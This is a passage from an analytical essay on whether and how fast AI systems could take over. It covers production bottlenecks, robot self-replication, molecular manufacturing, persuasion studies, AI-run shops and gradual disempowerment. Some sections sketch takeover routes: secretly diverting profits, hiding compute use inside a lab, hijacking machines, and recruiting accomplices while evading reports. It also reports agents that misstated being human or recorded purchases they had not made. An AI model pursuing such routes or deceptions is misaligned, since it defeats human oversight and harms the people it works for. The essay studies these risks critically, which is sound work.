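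This dependence gives a system that wants to survive a strong reason not to destroy humanity yet, but the system could still control people and keep them working. The dependence lasts only until machines can do the work, and companies are trying to build such machines because they would be profitable. How long people stay necessary depends on how quickly greater intelligence turns into physical capacity.

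### Intelligence saturation

The neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the economist Ioana Marinescu doubt that intelligence can do much without more physical capacity. Their paper *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025) divides production into two parts. The intelligence part is whatever someone could do remotely, such as writing a lesson plan. The physical part is whatever needs bodies, machines or presence, such as teaching children in a classroom. In *Intelligence saturation*, Kording gives the example of a baseball batter, who would miss some balls even with an infinitely clever brain because the batter's arms can move only so fast.

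Their model combines the two parts in what economists call a production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

*Y* = [*τP*^*ρ* + (1 − *τ*)*I*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*).

*Y* is output, *P* is the physical input, *I* is the intelligence input, and *τ* is the weight of the physical input. The elasticity of substitution, *σ* = 1/(1 − *ρ*), measures how easily one input can replace the other. When *σ* is zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like lorries and drivers. The higher *σ* is, the more easily extra intelligence makes up for a shortage of machines and manual labour.

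Suppose the weights are equal and the elasticity is 0.5, so that *ρ* = −1. The formula becomes *Y* = 2*PI*/(*P* + *I*). If both inputs start at 1, output is 1. Multiplying intelligence by ten while physical input stays the same raises output to 20/11, or about 1.8, and output stays below 2 however much intelligence is added. With an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes the square root of *P* × *I*, so output has no ceiling as intelligence grows.

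| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the intelligence | With 1,000 times | With unlimited intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No ceiling |

Output therefore has a ceiling only if the elasticity is below 1. Kording and Marinescu use 0.6, but they say that nobody has measured it directly. They took the figure from research on how easily American manufacturers replace workers with machines, reasoning that machines are closer to the physical input and workers closer to the intelligence input. The comparison is loose, because factory workers supply physical labor as well as thought. The height of the ceiling also depends on the weights. At an elasticity of 0.6, unlimited intelligence multiplies output by 2.8 if the physical part has a weight of 0.5, and by about 6 if it has a weight of 0.3.

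Kording is at least confident about the general point. "We kind of need actual stuff," he told Penn Today. This seems right for most of what an economy makes, but a limit on total output does not by itself make people safe. Cortés conquered the Aztec Empire without outproducing it, and an economy that doubled its output from the same factories could spend all the gain on weapons.

### Writing software and releasing it

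Software should be one of the easiest places for AI to avoid bottlenecks, since it is produced almost entirely digitally. Even there, large gains at one stage of production have shrunk before reaching users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier, when the tools were less common.

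Developers who had adopted every generation of tools, from automatic completion to agents that work alone, made 180 per cent more commits (saved sets of changes). They worked on only 50 per cent more projects and published only 30 per cent more releases (packaged versions that others can install). They produced about 17 times as many lines of code as before, though AI tools may simply write longer programs.

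Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort at the next. In the formula above, with equal weights, that elasticity would cap the gain from unlimited AI at 26 per cent. Their model chains several stages, so this cap does not apply directly to it, but the calculation illustrates how little a huge increase at one stage can add when the next stays the same.

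The researchers also found that the number of new apps on four large marketplaces had risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. Perhaps many of the extra apps were poor, or perhaps users need time to find the good ones. The data don't show which explanation is right, and they leave out software that companies write for their own use.

The bottleneck in this study was mostly human attention, which a superintelligence might not need. It could review and publish its own code unless people insisted on checking it first. The result is therefore better evidence of what happens while people control the last step than of a permanent limit on AI. Physical bottlenecks are different, because a system can't overcome a shortage of machines by taking over the remaining office work.

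### An industrial explosion

The main reply to the saturation argument is that the physical input, *P*, can grow. In Kording and Marinescu's formula, doubling both inputs doubles output, so the ceiling on output rises in proportion to *P*. One reader of Kording's essay objected that robots may now be limited mainly by a lack of intelligence rather than by their hardware. If so, better AI would soon increase the physical input too, by making robots more capable.

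Kording and Marinescu expect physical progress to lag far behind progress in AI. They say the price of using AI for a given task has been halving about every six months, while the capital used in the American economy grew by 3.4 per cent a year between 1987 and 2024. They also cite a 2021 publication that put the average price of an industrial robot at over $100,000 in 1995 and forecast that it would fall to about $20,000 in 2025, which means halving roughly every 13 years.

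In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) see the same lag but expect it to end. They cite a Goldman Sachs estimate that robot costs had recently fallen by 40 per cent in a year, much faster than the bank had predicted. They argue that once robots can make more robots, physical production will accelerate, as AI research might when AI systems do it. This acceleration would start later and more slowly than a rapid rise in AI capabilities, because physical tasks are more varied than AI research tasks and data on them are expensive to collect. A company can also run millions of copies of a new AI system almost at once, whereas even a perfect humanoid robot would take years to produce in millions.

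They expect physical growth to pass through three stages: people working under AI direction, fully automatic factories, and nanotechnology, with machines that build things at the scale of atoms. They call the paper a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions, but it gives numbers that others can check.

People might build the automatic factories themselves and let AI run them, even without a hostile AI system, because companies would want cheap labour and governments would want to keep up with their rivals' armies. Davidson and Hadshar point out that many routes to an AI takeover depend on AI controlling this new infrastructure, so the faster it grows, the sooner a takeover becomes possible. An AI system trying to build the factories secretly would have a much harder time. Lee points out in the same Understanding AI discussion that a large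 factory usually needs a permit and a workforce, and both the officials and the workers would want to know what it was making. A remote island would attract less attention at first, but the system would need to build a port and an airport there before it could build the factories.

### People working under AI direction

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold before robots replace human workers. They multiply three rough factors. Workers would become about twice as productive if AI watched through cameras and advised them as they worked, and better organisation would make firms about three times as productive. Office workers who lost their jobs to AI would then double output again by moving into manual work. The estimate for better organisation is based on the difference between the best firms and average ones, but some of that difference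 comes from equipment, brands and location, which good advice can't supply.

A laboratory trial in the summer of 2025 tested something close to the first factor. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to complete a set of biology tasks. The core tasks modelled the main steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to have the internet alone. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks.

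Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, chance could easily explain the difference. The data are compatible both with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters and with AI making it 2.6 times as high. The researchers had designed the trial on the assumption that 19 per cent would succeed without AI and 40 per cent with it.

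Growing cells was the easiest of the core tasks, and 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded at it, compared with 55 per cent of the other group. The difference just missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further through the steps of most tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

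Several details suggest why AI helped only modestly. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, probably because videos can show how to handle cells in a way that written advice can't. The AI models often got genetic sequences and reagents wrong, and beginners would have struggled to notice. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work, and those who used AI more did no better at growing cells.

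Davidson and Hadshar imagine a system that watches constantly and corrects each mistake as it happens, which is very different from answering typed questions. The AI models in the trial also dated from mid-2025 and were far from superintelligent. On the other hand, the participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which a person working secretly for an AI system would have to find or build. The trial is therefore weak evidence of the most a superintelligence could achieve with skilled and willing workers, but it shows that excellent scores on written biology tests do not necessarily lead to skill in the laboratory.

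### Robots that build robots

Because human physical labour would be the limit, the next step would be factories that run without it. Robots could then build more robots, so their number could grow exponentially. Davidson and Hadshar estimate how long that number would take to double with today's physical technology if unlimited AI labour controlled the machines.

The first of two estimates compares what American factories produce in a year with what the factories are worth. In 2022 manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings (the paper misprints both figures as billions). If all that output went into new equipment, it would double the stock in about two years. Round-the-clock operation and better management might bring this down to a year or less. But the estimate leaves out other industries, such as the mines, power stations and railways that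 supply the factories. These would also have to double once their spare capacity ran out.

The other estimate is of how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive per hour would do work worth $240,000 a year. It would earn back a build cost of $100,000 in five months. But that cost assumes that a factory already exists, and building new factories in a few weeks would be far more expensive, if it were possible at all. After allowing for this, the authors again arrive at roughly a year in the main text, though one passage in the appendix suggests a few years.

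The pace would then increase as producers learned to make robots more cheaply. Based on experience in other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. Small changes in these assumptions have large effects. The table shows how long growing from 100,000 robots to a billion would take, which requires about 13 doublings. The last row uses the recent doubling time of the world's stock of robots, which was six years.

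| First doubling takes | Doublings before the pace doubles | Time to reach a billion robots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 2 years |
| 1 year | 3 | 6 years |
| 1 year | 5 | 8 years |
| 2 years | 5 | 17 years |
| 6 years | The pace never changes | 80 years |

In the middle rows, most of the time passes while there are still few robots. If the first doubling takes a year and the pace doubles after every three doublings, the first three take three of the six years and bring the total to only 800,000 robots. During those years, people would still do most of the world's physical work and could see the factories being built. Later doublings could come too fast for governments to respond to each one.

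In Forethought's podcast *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), the researcher Damon Binder gives a similar estimate. He used input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other, to estimate how fast an economy could reproduce itself if labour were free. This method accounts for mines and railways better than looking at factories alone. He also arrives at roughly one doubling a year, even with conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. The person who reposted the interview on the EA Forum commented that Binder's analysis shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. This is a fair criticism of both estimates, because an economy doubles at this speed only if its owners put nearly everything it makes into further growth and no essential part lags behind.

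Davidson and Hadshar recognise the second problem, that one kind of machine or building could hold up everything else if it can't get cheaper as fast as robots do. They also accept that scarce materials might slow growth, but think it unlikely because producers have always found substitutes or better ways to mine. They cite solar panels, smartphones and electric cars as goods whose numbers have doubled about every two years. All three could grow that fast because they drew steel, energy and workers from a much larger economy, which wouldn't be possible if the whole economy had to double.

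Their estimate of the eventual top speed is even less reliable. They suppose that robots could use 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth, enough to run 100 trillion of them at the power consumption of a human body. If costs kept falling at the rates seen in other industries until there were that many robots, the doubling time would shrink to a few days on their cautious assumptions and to less than a second on their boldest. A factory can't double itself in a second, so the boldest extrapolation goes too far. They prefer to use animals as a guide. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, and rats in about six weeks, so they treat doubling in days or weeks as the upper limit on speed. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* argues for weekly doublings but also discusses limits from natural resources.

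Today's robots are far from this. In 2025, manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots, according to the research firm Omdia. Davidson and Hadshar estimated that fewer than 100,000 had ever been made by May of that year, many of them small robots for conversation and teaching. Factories installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, which put the number in use at about 4.7 million. But most of these are arms that repeat a programmed movement in one place, and people still build and repair them.

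Reliability is harder to judge, because most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. Figure, an American robot maker, reported in November 2025 that its humanoid robots had spent 11 months at a BMW factory in South Carolina and loaded more than 90,000 metal parts. They ran for about 1,250 of the roughly 8,000 hours in that period, far from the continuous work that Davidson and Hadshar assume. The forearm, with its many small joints and wires, broke down most often.

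Robots have also begun to do less repetitive work without help. Physical Intelligence, another American company, reported in the same month that one of its robots had made espresso for 13 hours and another had folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. Other robots still need human help. In October 2025, the company 1X began taking orders for a home robot that a remote human operator would guide through chores it had not learned.

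Remote operation tests the idea that robots lack intelligence more than hardware. In 2024 a team at Stanford University built a two-armed robot for about $32,000. It could cook a three-course meal with a person steering it, but not alone, so its arms were good enough and it lacked control. This supports Kording's reader on many household and factory tasks. A superintelligence could probably make existing robots far more useful with better software, perhaps within days. But it would need better parts to stop their forearms wearing out, and more factories to raise production from 13,000 new robots a year to 13 million.

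### Molecular manufacturing

A much faster takeover would require a way to make things without large factories. The usual proposal is molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines would build objects by putting molecules in exact positions. The engineer Eric Drexler popularised the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and set out the physics in *Nanosystems* (1992). Machines that could copy themselves at this scale would need very little equipment to start with, and small things are generally faster to build than large ones. Bacteria, for example, can double in number in hours.

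In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky sketches a takeover that depends on this technology. An AI system designs proteins that assemble into a microscopic factory, which builds sturdier machines that multiply using sunlight and air. He considers this a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, since it might think of something better. If he is right, the system would need hardly any physical resources at the start, and people could not rely on the years of factory building in the table for protection.

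Drexler and his critics have disagreed for decades about whether such machines can work. The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that a machine's "fingers" would be too fat to manipulate single atoms in such a small space, and too sticky to let go of them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that his machines would guide reactive molecules into place. Living cells already contain machinery that assembles proteins from smaller molecules in a set order.

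Cells prove that molecular machines can copy themselves, but not that Drexler's designs will work. Cells build soft structures in water from a limited set of ingredients, while many of his designs use hard, diamond-like materials. In 2006, a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient molecular manufacturing might become, and recommended experiments to find out.

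In 2023 titotal investigated the "diamondoid bacteria" in Yudkowsky's scenario. He found that a small group of researchers had produced designs and computer simulations, but that there had been very little experimental progress towards building anything in diamond this way. He thinks the technology is probably a dead end, at least for the near future. Slow progress by a few underfunded people is weak evidence that the technology is impossible, but it means a superintelligence would have few measurements to start from.

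Even if molecular manufacturing is possible, someone has to develop it. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to do most of this by calculation, and he can point to AlphaFold 2's success with proteins. But AlphaFold 2 learned from a collection of measured examples, and nobody has one for diamond-like machines. In another discussion on Understanding AI, Lee argues that a million fast AI systems could design a rocket quickly, but somebody would still have to build and test it. A reader replied that engineers know enough about steel and concrete to get a new skyscraper design right the first time, so they don't need to learn from collapsed prototypes.

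Both examples are sound, but molecular manufacturing is currently more like the rocket, or worse, since engineers have built many rockets. The reader's stronger point is that a superintelligence could still rely on tests if it needed so few that people couldn't react in time. If each round of building and measuring takes a week, 500 rounds take almost ten years, while 50 take less than a year. Running several designs in parallel would shorten this further, as long as the system had enough laboratory equipment and didn't raise suspicion by using it. Nobody knows how many rounds would be needed, so confidence in a takeover within days is as hard to justify as confidence that it could never happen.

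### RAND's study of human extinction

In 2025 the American research organisation RAND published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction by means that people already understand. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in *Scientific American*'s *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this by examining nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the climate. They asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

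They concluded that a nuclear war would be catastrophic but would probably leave survivors, because people are so numerous and widespread. They could not rule out extinction by the other two means, though either would be immensely difficult and could not happen by accident. Vermeer says an AI system would need four things to succeed: the aim of causing extinction, control of the physical systems involved, the ability to get people's help and conceal what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating without people.

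The method is useful for checking claims that extinction would be easy, because it involves spelling out each step. It is less useful for setting an upper limit on the danger, since the team considered only threats that people have already thought of. Extinction is also a much harder goal than takeover, which could leave most people unharmed.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* uses this difference to criticize the study. It argues that once people have lost control, they will probably not regain it, so an AI system could take as long as it liked over anything it did next. The system would then have little need to hide. It also would not have to manage without people immediately, because it could have them run the power stations and chip factories while it built their replacements. But it would first have to gain control while people still ran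 everything it needed and could refuse to keep doing so.

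## Could AI systems gain money, computing power and human cooperation?

Whether people cooperate with someone depends largely on that person's affordances, the actions that a society leaves open to them. Two managers of equal ability will achieve very different things if only one of them can sign for a loan, dismiss staff and reach a minister by phone. Nobody would carry out that manager's orders if they came from a stranger.

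Grace argues that AI systems may start with very few opportunities to act. Without the legal rights people have, they would be at a disadvantage in trade and politics. They may not be paid, because a system trained to do a job doesn't need wages to motivate it, and its earnings go to its owner. Suppose an AI system manages $1 million and makes 20 per cent a year. If it could keep and reinvest the profits, it would have $6.2 million after ten years. If the owner takes the profits and the system secretly diverts 1 per cent of them, the system would gain $2,000 in the first year.

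Grace also thinks AI systems make untrustworthy employees, because people don't understand them well enough to know what they value or how they will behave in a particular case. Even a system that works as well as a person is a worse choice if nobody can be sure that it does. An employer who needs reliability may prefer a person who uses AI tools that have no goals of their own. But employers will accept more risk to use a system that is better at its job, so distrust protects people least against the most capable systems.

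Patel reaches a similar view by considering why Donald Trump is powerful. Hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate, and it gives him a lot of authority. Patel thinks games like Diplomacy and Go mislead people about power, because their designers set out to reward strategic reasoning and little else. One reader replied that Trump has little sense of what his authority makes possible, because he doesn't know what physics and technology would allow so much human labour to achieve. An adviser that did know could achieve a great deal through a president without any authority of its own.

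### Borrowed authority

An AI system doesn't need rights and authority of its own if people who have them will act for it. It could pay, persuade or deceive them. Property law is also a weaker barrier than it seems, because it is possible to control money without owning it. Anyone who knows the private key to a cryptocurrency account can spend the money in it, even if it legally belongs to someone else. Managers routinely control other people's money, such as pension savings.

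AI systems have already attracted money. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted on the social network X. The chatbot later promoted a cryptocurrency whose total value briefly passed $1 billion. But its creator, Andy Ayrey, controlled its accounts and therefore the money.

Deception can work quickly. Early in 2024, criminals used AI-generated video to impersonate senior colleagues of an employee at the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong, and convinced the employee to transfer about $25 million. An AI system could do the same without human accomplices. Impersonation works better for a single theft than for running an organisation, because it fails once someone contacts the real person.

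### Businesses run by AI

A system could also earn money honestly. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic had an agent, a modified version of its model Claude, run a small shop in its San Francisco office. After the first phase, Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the agent, which had lost money, sold tungsten cubes far too cheaply and claimed to be a person wearing a blue blazer.

In the second phase, newer models and better tools largely eliminated loss-making weeks, and the business expanded to New York and London. One of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Giving it an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, helped less. The two agents sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it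 refused them.

Claudius became fairly good at serving honest customers but remained easy to trick. One employee convinced it, without evidence, that a colleague named Mihir had been elected its chief executive. It was ready to sign a contract to buy onions later at a fixed price, which a 1958 American law forbids. It also tried to hire a security guard for less than California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to hire anyone. Anthropic suspects that many of these problems came from training models to be helpful, so a superintelligence with different training might not have them. Because Claudius had no means of paying for anything and had to check with a person before each purchase, its profits are evidence of skill at running a shop but little evidence of whether it could have acted independently.

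Andon Labs, the start-up that built the shop with Anthropic, later gave its agents more freedom. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a San Francisco gift shop managed by an agent named Luna. According to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, Luna found painters on Yelp, instructed them by phone, paid them and reviewed their work. It also interviewed job candidates and did not always tell them that it was AI. According to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), Luna handles hiring, stock and prices, while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves.

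The shop soon lost about $13,000. Luna calculated that it had to earn about $500 a day to break even, and rent alone was about $250 a day. Luna projected a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) cited a local report that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna also dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after being reminded of the lateness policy it had written.

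Andon's chief executive, Lukas Petersson, is more optimistic. He says in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) that he doesn't think people could run the machine much better, and that a café his company's agents manage in Sweden passed a labour inspection. He concedes that simple businesses suit the agents best. When about 25 journalists gave one agent dozens of orders at once, it lost track of several, recorded purchases it had not made and finally bought everything the night before the deadline.

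Luna's human staff show that people will take instructions from an AI system, at least for pay. But Andon Labs employs them and guarantees their wages, and it signed the lease on the shop. They may be obeying Andon Labs as much as Luna, and they could ignore Luna if the company told them to.

Simulated businesses make AI agents easier to compare, because every agent faces the same market. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson had each AI agent run a simulated vending machine, with a second agent acting as the worker who stocked it and collected the cash. The best model made more money on average than the one person who tried the task, but every model failed in some runs, for example after misreading a delivery date. A later version lasts a simulated year, and another has several agents compete.

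*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) set a harder task based on sales records from 99 real vending machines. Each agent managed 20 machines for 180 simulated days, starting with 40,000 yuan. It had to choose from 1,372 products, order stock days ahead and pay for every visit to refill a machine. The researchers compared five recent models with a simple program that restocks using standard formulas.

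| Manager | Average final assets (thousand yuan) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 |
| Rule-based program | 211 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 |
| Kimi K3 | 92 |

All 15 runs made money, but only GPT-6.1 Sol beat the program, in all three of its runs. The other models made mistakes that a careful shopkeeper would notice. In one run, Kimi K3 ordered 80 more units of a product that wasn't selling, when it already had 2,158 in the warehouse. GLM-5.3-Flash corrected an impossible delivery plan, then made the same plan again five days later. Assets grew more slowly near the end than near the beginning in 13 of the 15 runs, so the agents did not obviously become better managers with experience. Each model had only three runs in one simulated market, but the gap between GPT-6.1 Sol and the others is large.

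In the simulation, GPT-6.1 Sol gained about 269,000 yuan, or roughly $38,000, while using about $240 of computing. If it could do this in reality and keep the money, it could easily pay for its own computing. But the simulation gave it machines, a warehouse, staff and starting cash, which a real system would have to get from somebody.

### Changing opinions and commanding loyalty

AI systems might gain money, computing power and human cooperation by persuading people, and they are already more persuasive than human experts, at least in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with an AI system or a person, without being told which, and then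 rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with the control group, and how many more points the AI systems moved it.

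| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held it to roughly human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted the change in opinion well, and it hardly mattered whether the claims were true. The AI systems' advantage therefore came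 mostly from writing more, faster, rather than from a deeper understanding of the people they were talking to, though a superintelligence might have both.

In the fourth experiment, people received £1 and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group. An AI system increased it by 21.3 pence.

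These effects faded. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. Among those who replied, the AI systems' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After four and a half months, neither the AI system nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. Repeated conversations might sustain or strengthen the effects, but the experiments did not test this.

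Persuading a stranger to give away another 21 pence is very different from persuading an engineer to keep a data centre running against orders. The engineer would have to take a personal risk, and keep taking it while colleagues, family and superiors argued against it. In the experiments, nobody except the participants themselves argued for the opposing view. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that all their persuaders were strangers, and that AI may have no advantage over people the audience already knows and trusts.

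Some people become attached to AI systems they have used for a long time. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored it for paying customers within days. Grace worries about this kind of sympathy. She imagines AI systems that have no property, votes or pay, but speak so movingly about being an oppressed minority who suffer that people might hand them power. But OpenAI retired GPT-4o the following February despite further protests, so users' affection did not give them control over the model.

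A system that needs only a few accomplices doesn't have to win over the public. It could talk to thousands of people at once and look for those who are lonely, greedy or angry with their employer. But people who refuse might report it. If one person in a hundred reports an improper request, the system has about a 60 per cent chance of approaching 50 people without being reported, but less than a 1 per cent chance of approaching 500 (0.99^500). It could improve these odds by sounding people out before asking for anything improper, as people who recruit spies do, though some of them still get caught.

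### Computing power

More computing power would let a system think faster and run more copies of itself. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, AI models' success rate on the separate tasks involved in self-replication rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years. The institute cautioned that success in these simplified tests does not show that a model could copy itself under real conditions.

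A copied system also needs hardware to run on. In 2025 a server with eight of the processors that run large models cost very roughly $20 an hour to rent, or about $175,000 a year. The $38,000 that GPT-6.1 Sol earned in its simulated half-year would pay for about 11 weeks. Honest earnings on this scale could keep a system running for a while, but the system would need a far larger business to match even a small fraction of the computing power that AI companies and governments could use against it.

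Hijacking other people's computers might give an AI system more computing power, but the owners can notice slow machines, odd network traffic and high electricity bills. A system inside an AI company could more easily stay there and use the powerful computers its developers already provide, as long as it hid what it was using them for. The developers also have strong commercial reasons to add more.

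### Handing over control

People may also transfer control to AI systems openly, because the systems do the work better or more cheaply. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems take over these roles, people lose that leverage even if they can still vote.

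Changes in one area can then reinforce changes in another. If most income comes from AI-run firms, governments have more reason to listen to those firms than to voters. The firms can also pay for lobbying and media, which influence what voters want. This can happen even if no AI system seeks power and each does exactly what its user asked. Oil-rich states are a rough precedent, since many depend little on taxpayers and give them little say. Norway is an encouraging exception, but it was already an established democracy when it found oil.

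Patel's expectation that automated firms will beat their competitors "in normal capitalist ways" describes the economic part of this process. How long it would take depends on how much faster those firms grow. If automated firms start with 1 per cent of the economy and grow at a yearly rate *g* while the rest grows at 3 per cent, they reach half of it after

*t* = ln 99 / ln((1 + *g*)/1.03)

years. This gives about 30 years if they grow by 20 per cent a year, 12 years at 50 per cent and 7 years if they double every year. The slowest of these rates would leave time for several changes of government. The fastest would require machines and factories to multiply about as quickly as the most optimistic forecasts allow.

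If AI systems' earnings go to shareholders, as Grace expects, the shareholders may keep control because they can replace a manager that stops serving them. Many people expect this, but owning a company doesn't guarantee control over it. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means observed in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932) that shareholders in large American companies had already lost much of their control to managers. AI managers could be harder to supervise if they made thousands of decisions an hour for reasons the shareholders could not follow. Even if a few owners kept control, the rest of humanity might lose its influence to them rather than to AI systems.

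In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that market forces encourage firms to keep AI under control. Poorly controlled systems make expensive mistakes, which gives firms good reasons to supervise them, and regulators can force careless firms to do the same. Narayanan and Kapoor expect supervising AI to become a growing share of human work. Claudius and Luna both did better when people corrected them, which supports this argument, but it weakens once supervisors stop improving the results. In chess, for some years after computers overtook the world champion, a person working with a program could beat the program alone, but today the person adds little or nothing. If the same became true in business, a firm that insisted on human approval would be paying for supervision that slowed its decisions without improving them.

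Grace objects more broadly that the usual argument for AI takeover would apply equally well to corporations. Corporations pursue goals, seek power and can do things far beyond any individual, yet people mostly keep them under control. She notes a possible reply, that corporations consist of people who restrain them, but the argument for takeover would then depend on AI systems lacking that restraint. Automating firms would remove at least some of the people who provide it.

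The East India Company shows that a corporation can come to rule a large territory and that a state can still take it away. The company began in 1600 as a group of London merchants, and by the early nineteenth century it ruled much of India with an army of some 200,000 men, most of them Indian. It gained power through trade, loans, local alliances and war, and many people served it for regular pay. In 1858, after a large rebellion that began among the company's own soldiers, the British government took over its territories. Parliament could do this because the company still depended on a charter that Parliament could change, and on British officers who obeyed the Crown.

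Voters and regulators have similar powers over automated firms. British law, for example, requires every company to have at least one human director. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegating authority does not by itself disempower people permanently, because they may keep the right to decide, alternatives to switch to and institutions that can revise the arrangement. These safeguards can weaken even if the law doesn't change. A human director may sign whatever the AI system recommends, and a government may be unable to switch off the systems that run its hospitals and tax offices because nobody remembers how to do the work without them.

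Gradual transfer supports the claim that AI systems would win eventually, but much less the claim that they would win quickly. Firms, laws and habits take years to change, though perhaps an industrial explosion would speed this up. Gradual transfer is also a reason to think the starting position matters, because AI systems that began with no property or rights could end up in charge only if people kept giving them contracts, budgets and authority. This route does not require superintelligence, since an AI manager only has to be a little better or cheaper than the person it replaces.

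## Would AI systems coordinate better than people do?

People owe most of their power over other species to working together and sharing what they know, but they often do both badly. Countries fail to make agreements that would benefit all of them, and departments of the same company duplicate each other's work. If AI systems avoided these failures, a large group of them could be much more powerful than the same number of equally intelligent people, even if no single system was superintelligent.

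### Why groups of people underperform

Groups achieve less than they could because their members want different things, spend effort keeping one another informed, doubt one another's promises, and leave work to others.

Economists use the term "free riding" for leaving the work to others. Suppose ten people can each put £10 into a fund, and an organiser doubles the total and divides it equally. If everyone pays, each person gets £20 back and so gains £10. But each person's £10 adds only £2 to their own share, so anyone who keeps the money is £8 better off, whatever the others do and however intelligent the group is.

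Conflicting interests can also prevent agreement between perfectly rational people. Suppose a buyer and a seller each know privately what a house is worth to them, and either can walk away. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that, in general, no bargaining procedure can guarantee a sale whenever both would gain from one, unless an outsider subsidises it. The seller has a reason to overstate what the house is worth to them and the buyer has a reason to understate it, so they sometimes miss a sale that would have benefited both.

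The political scientist James Fearon used similar reasoning in 1995 to explain why rational states go to war. Fighting harms both sides, so there is usually a peaceful deal that both would prefer. But a state that is growing stronger can't convincingly promise to keep to today's terms once it can demand better ones. People would have the same problem with an AI system that offered to share power with them while it was still weak.

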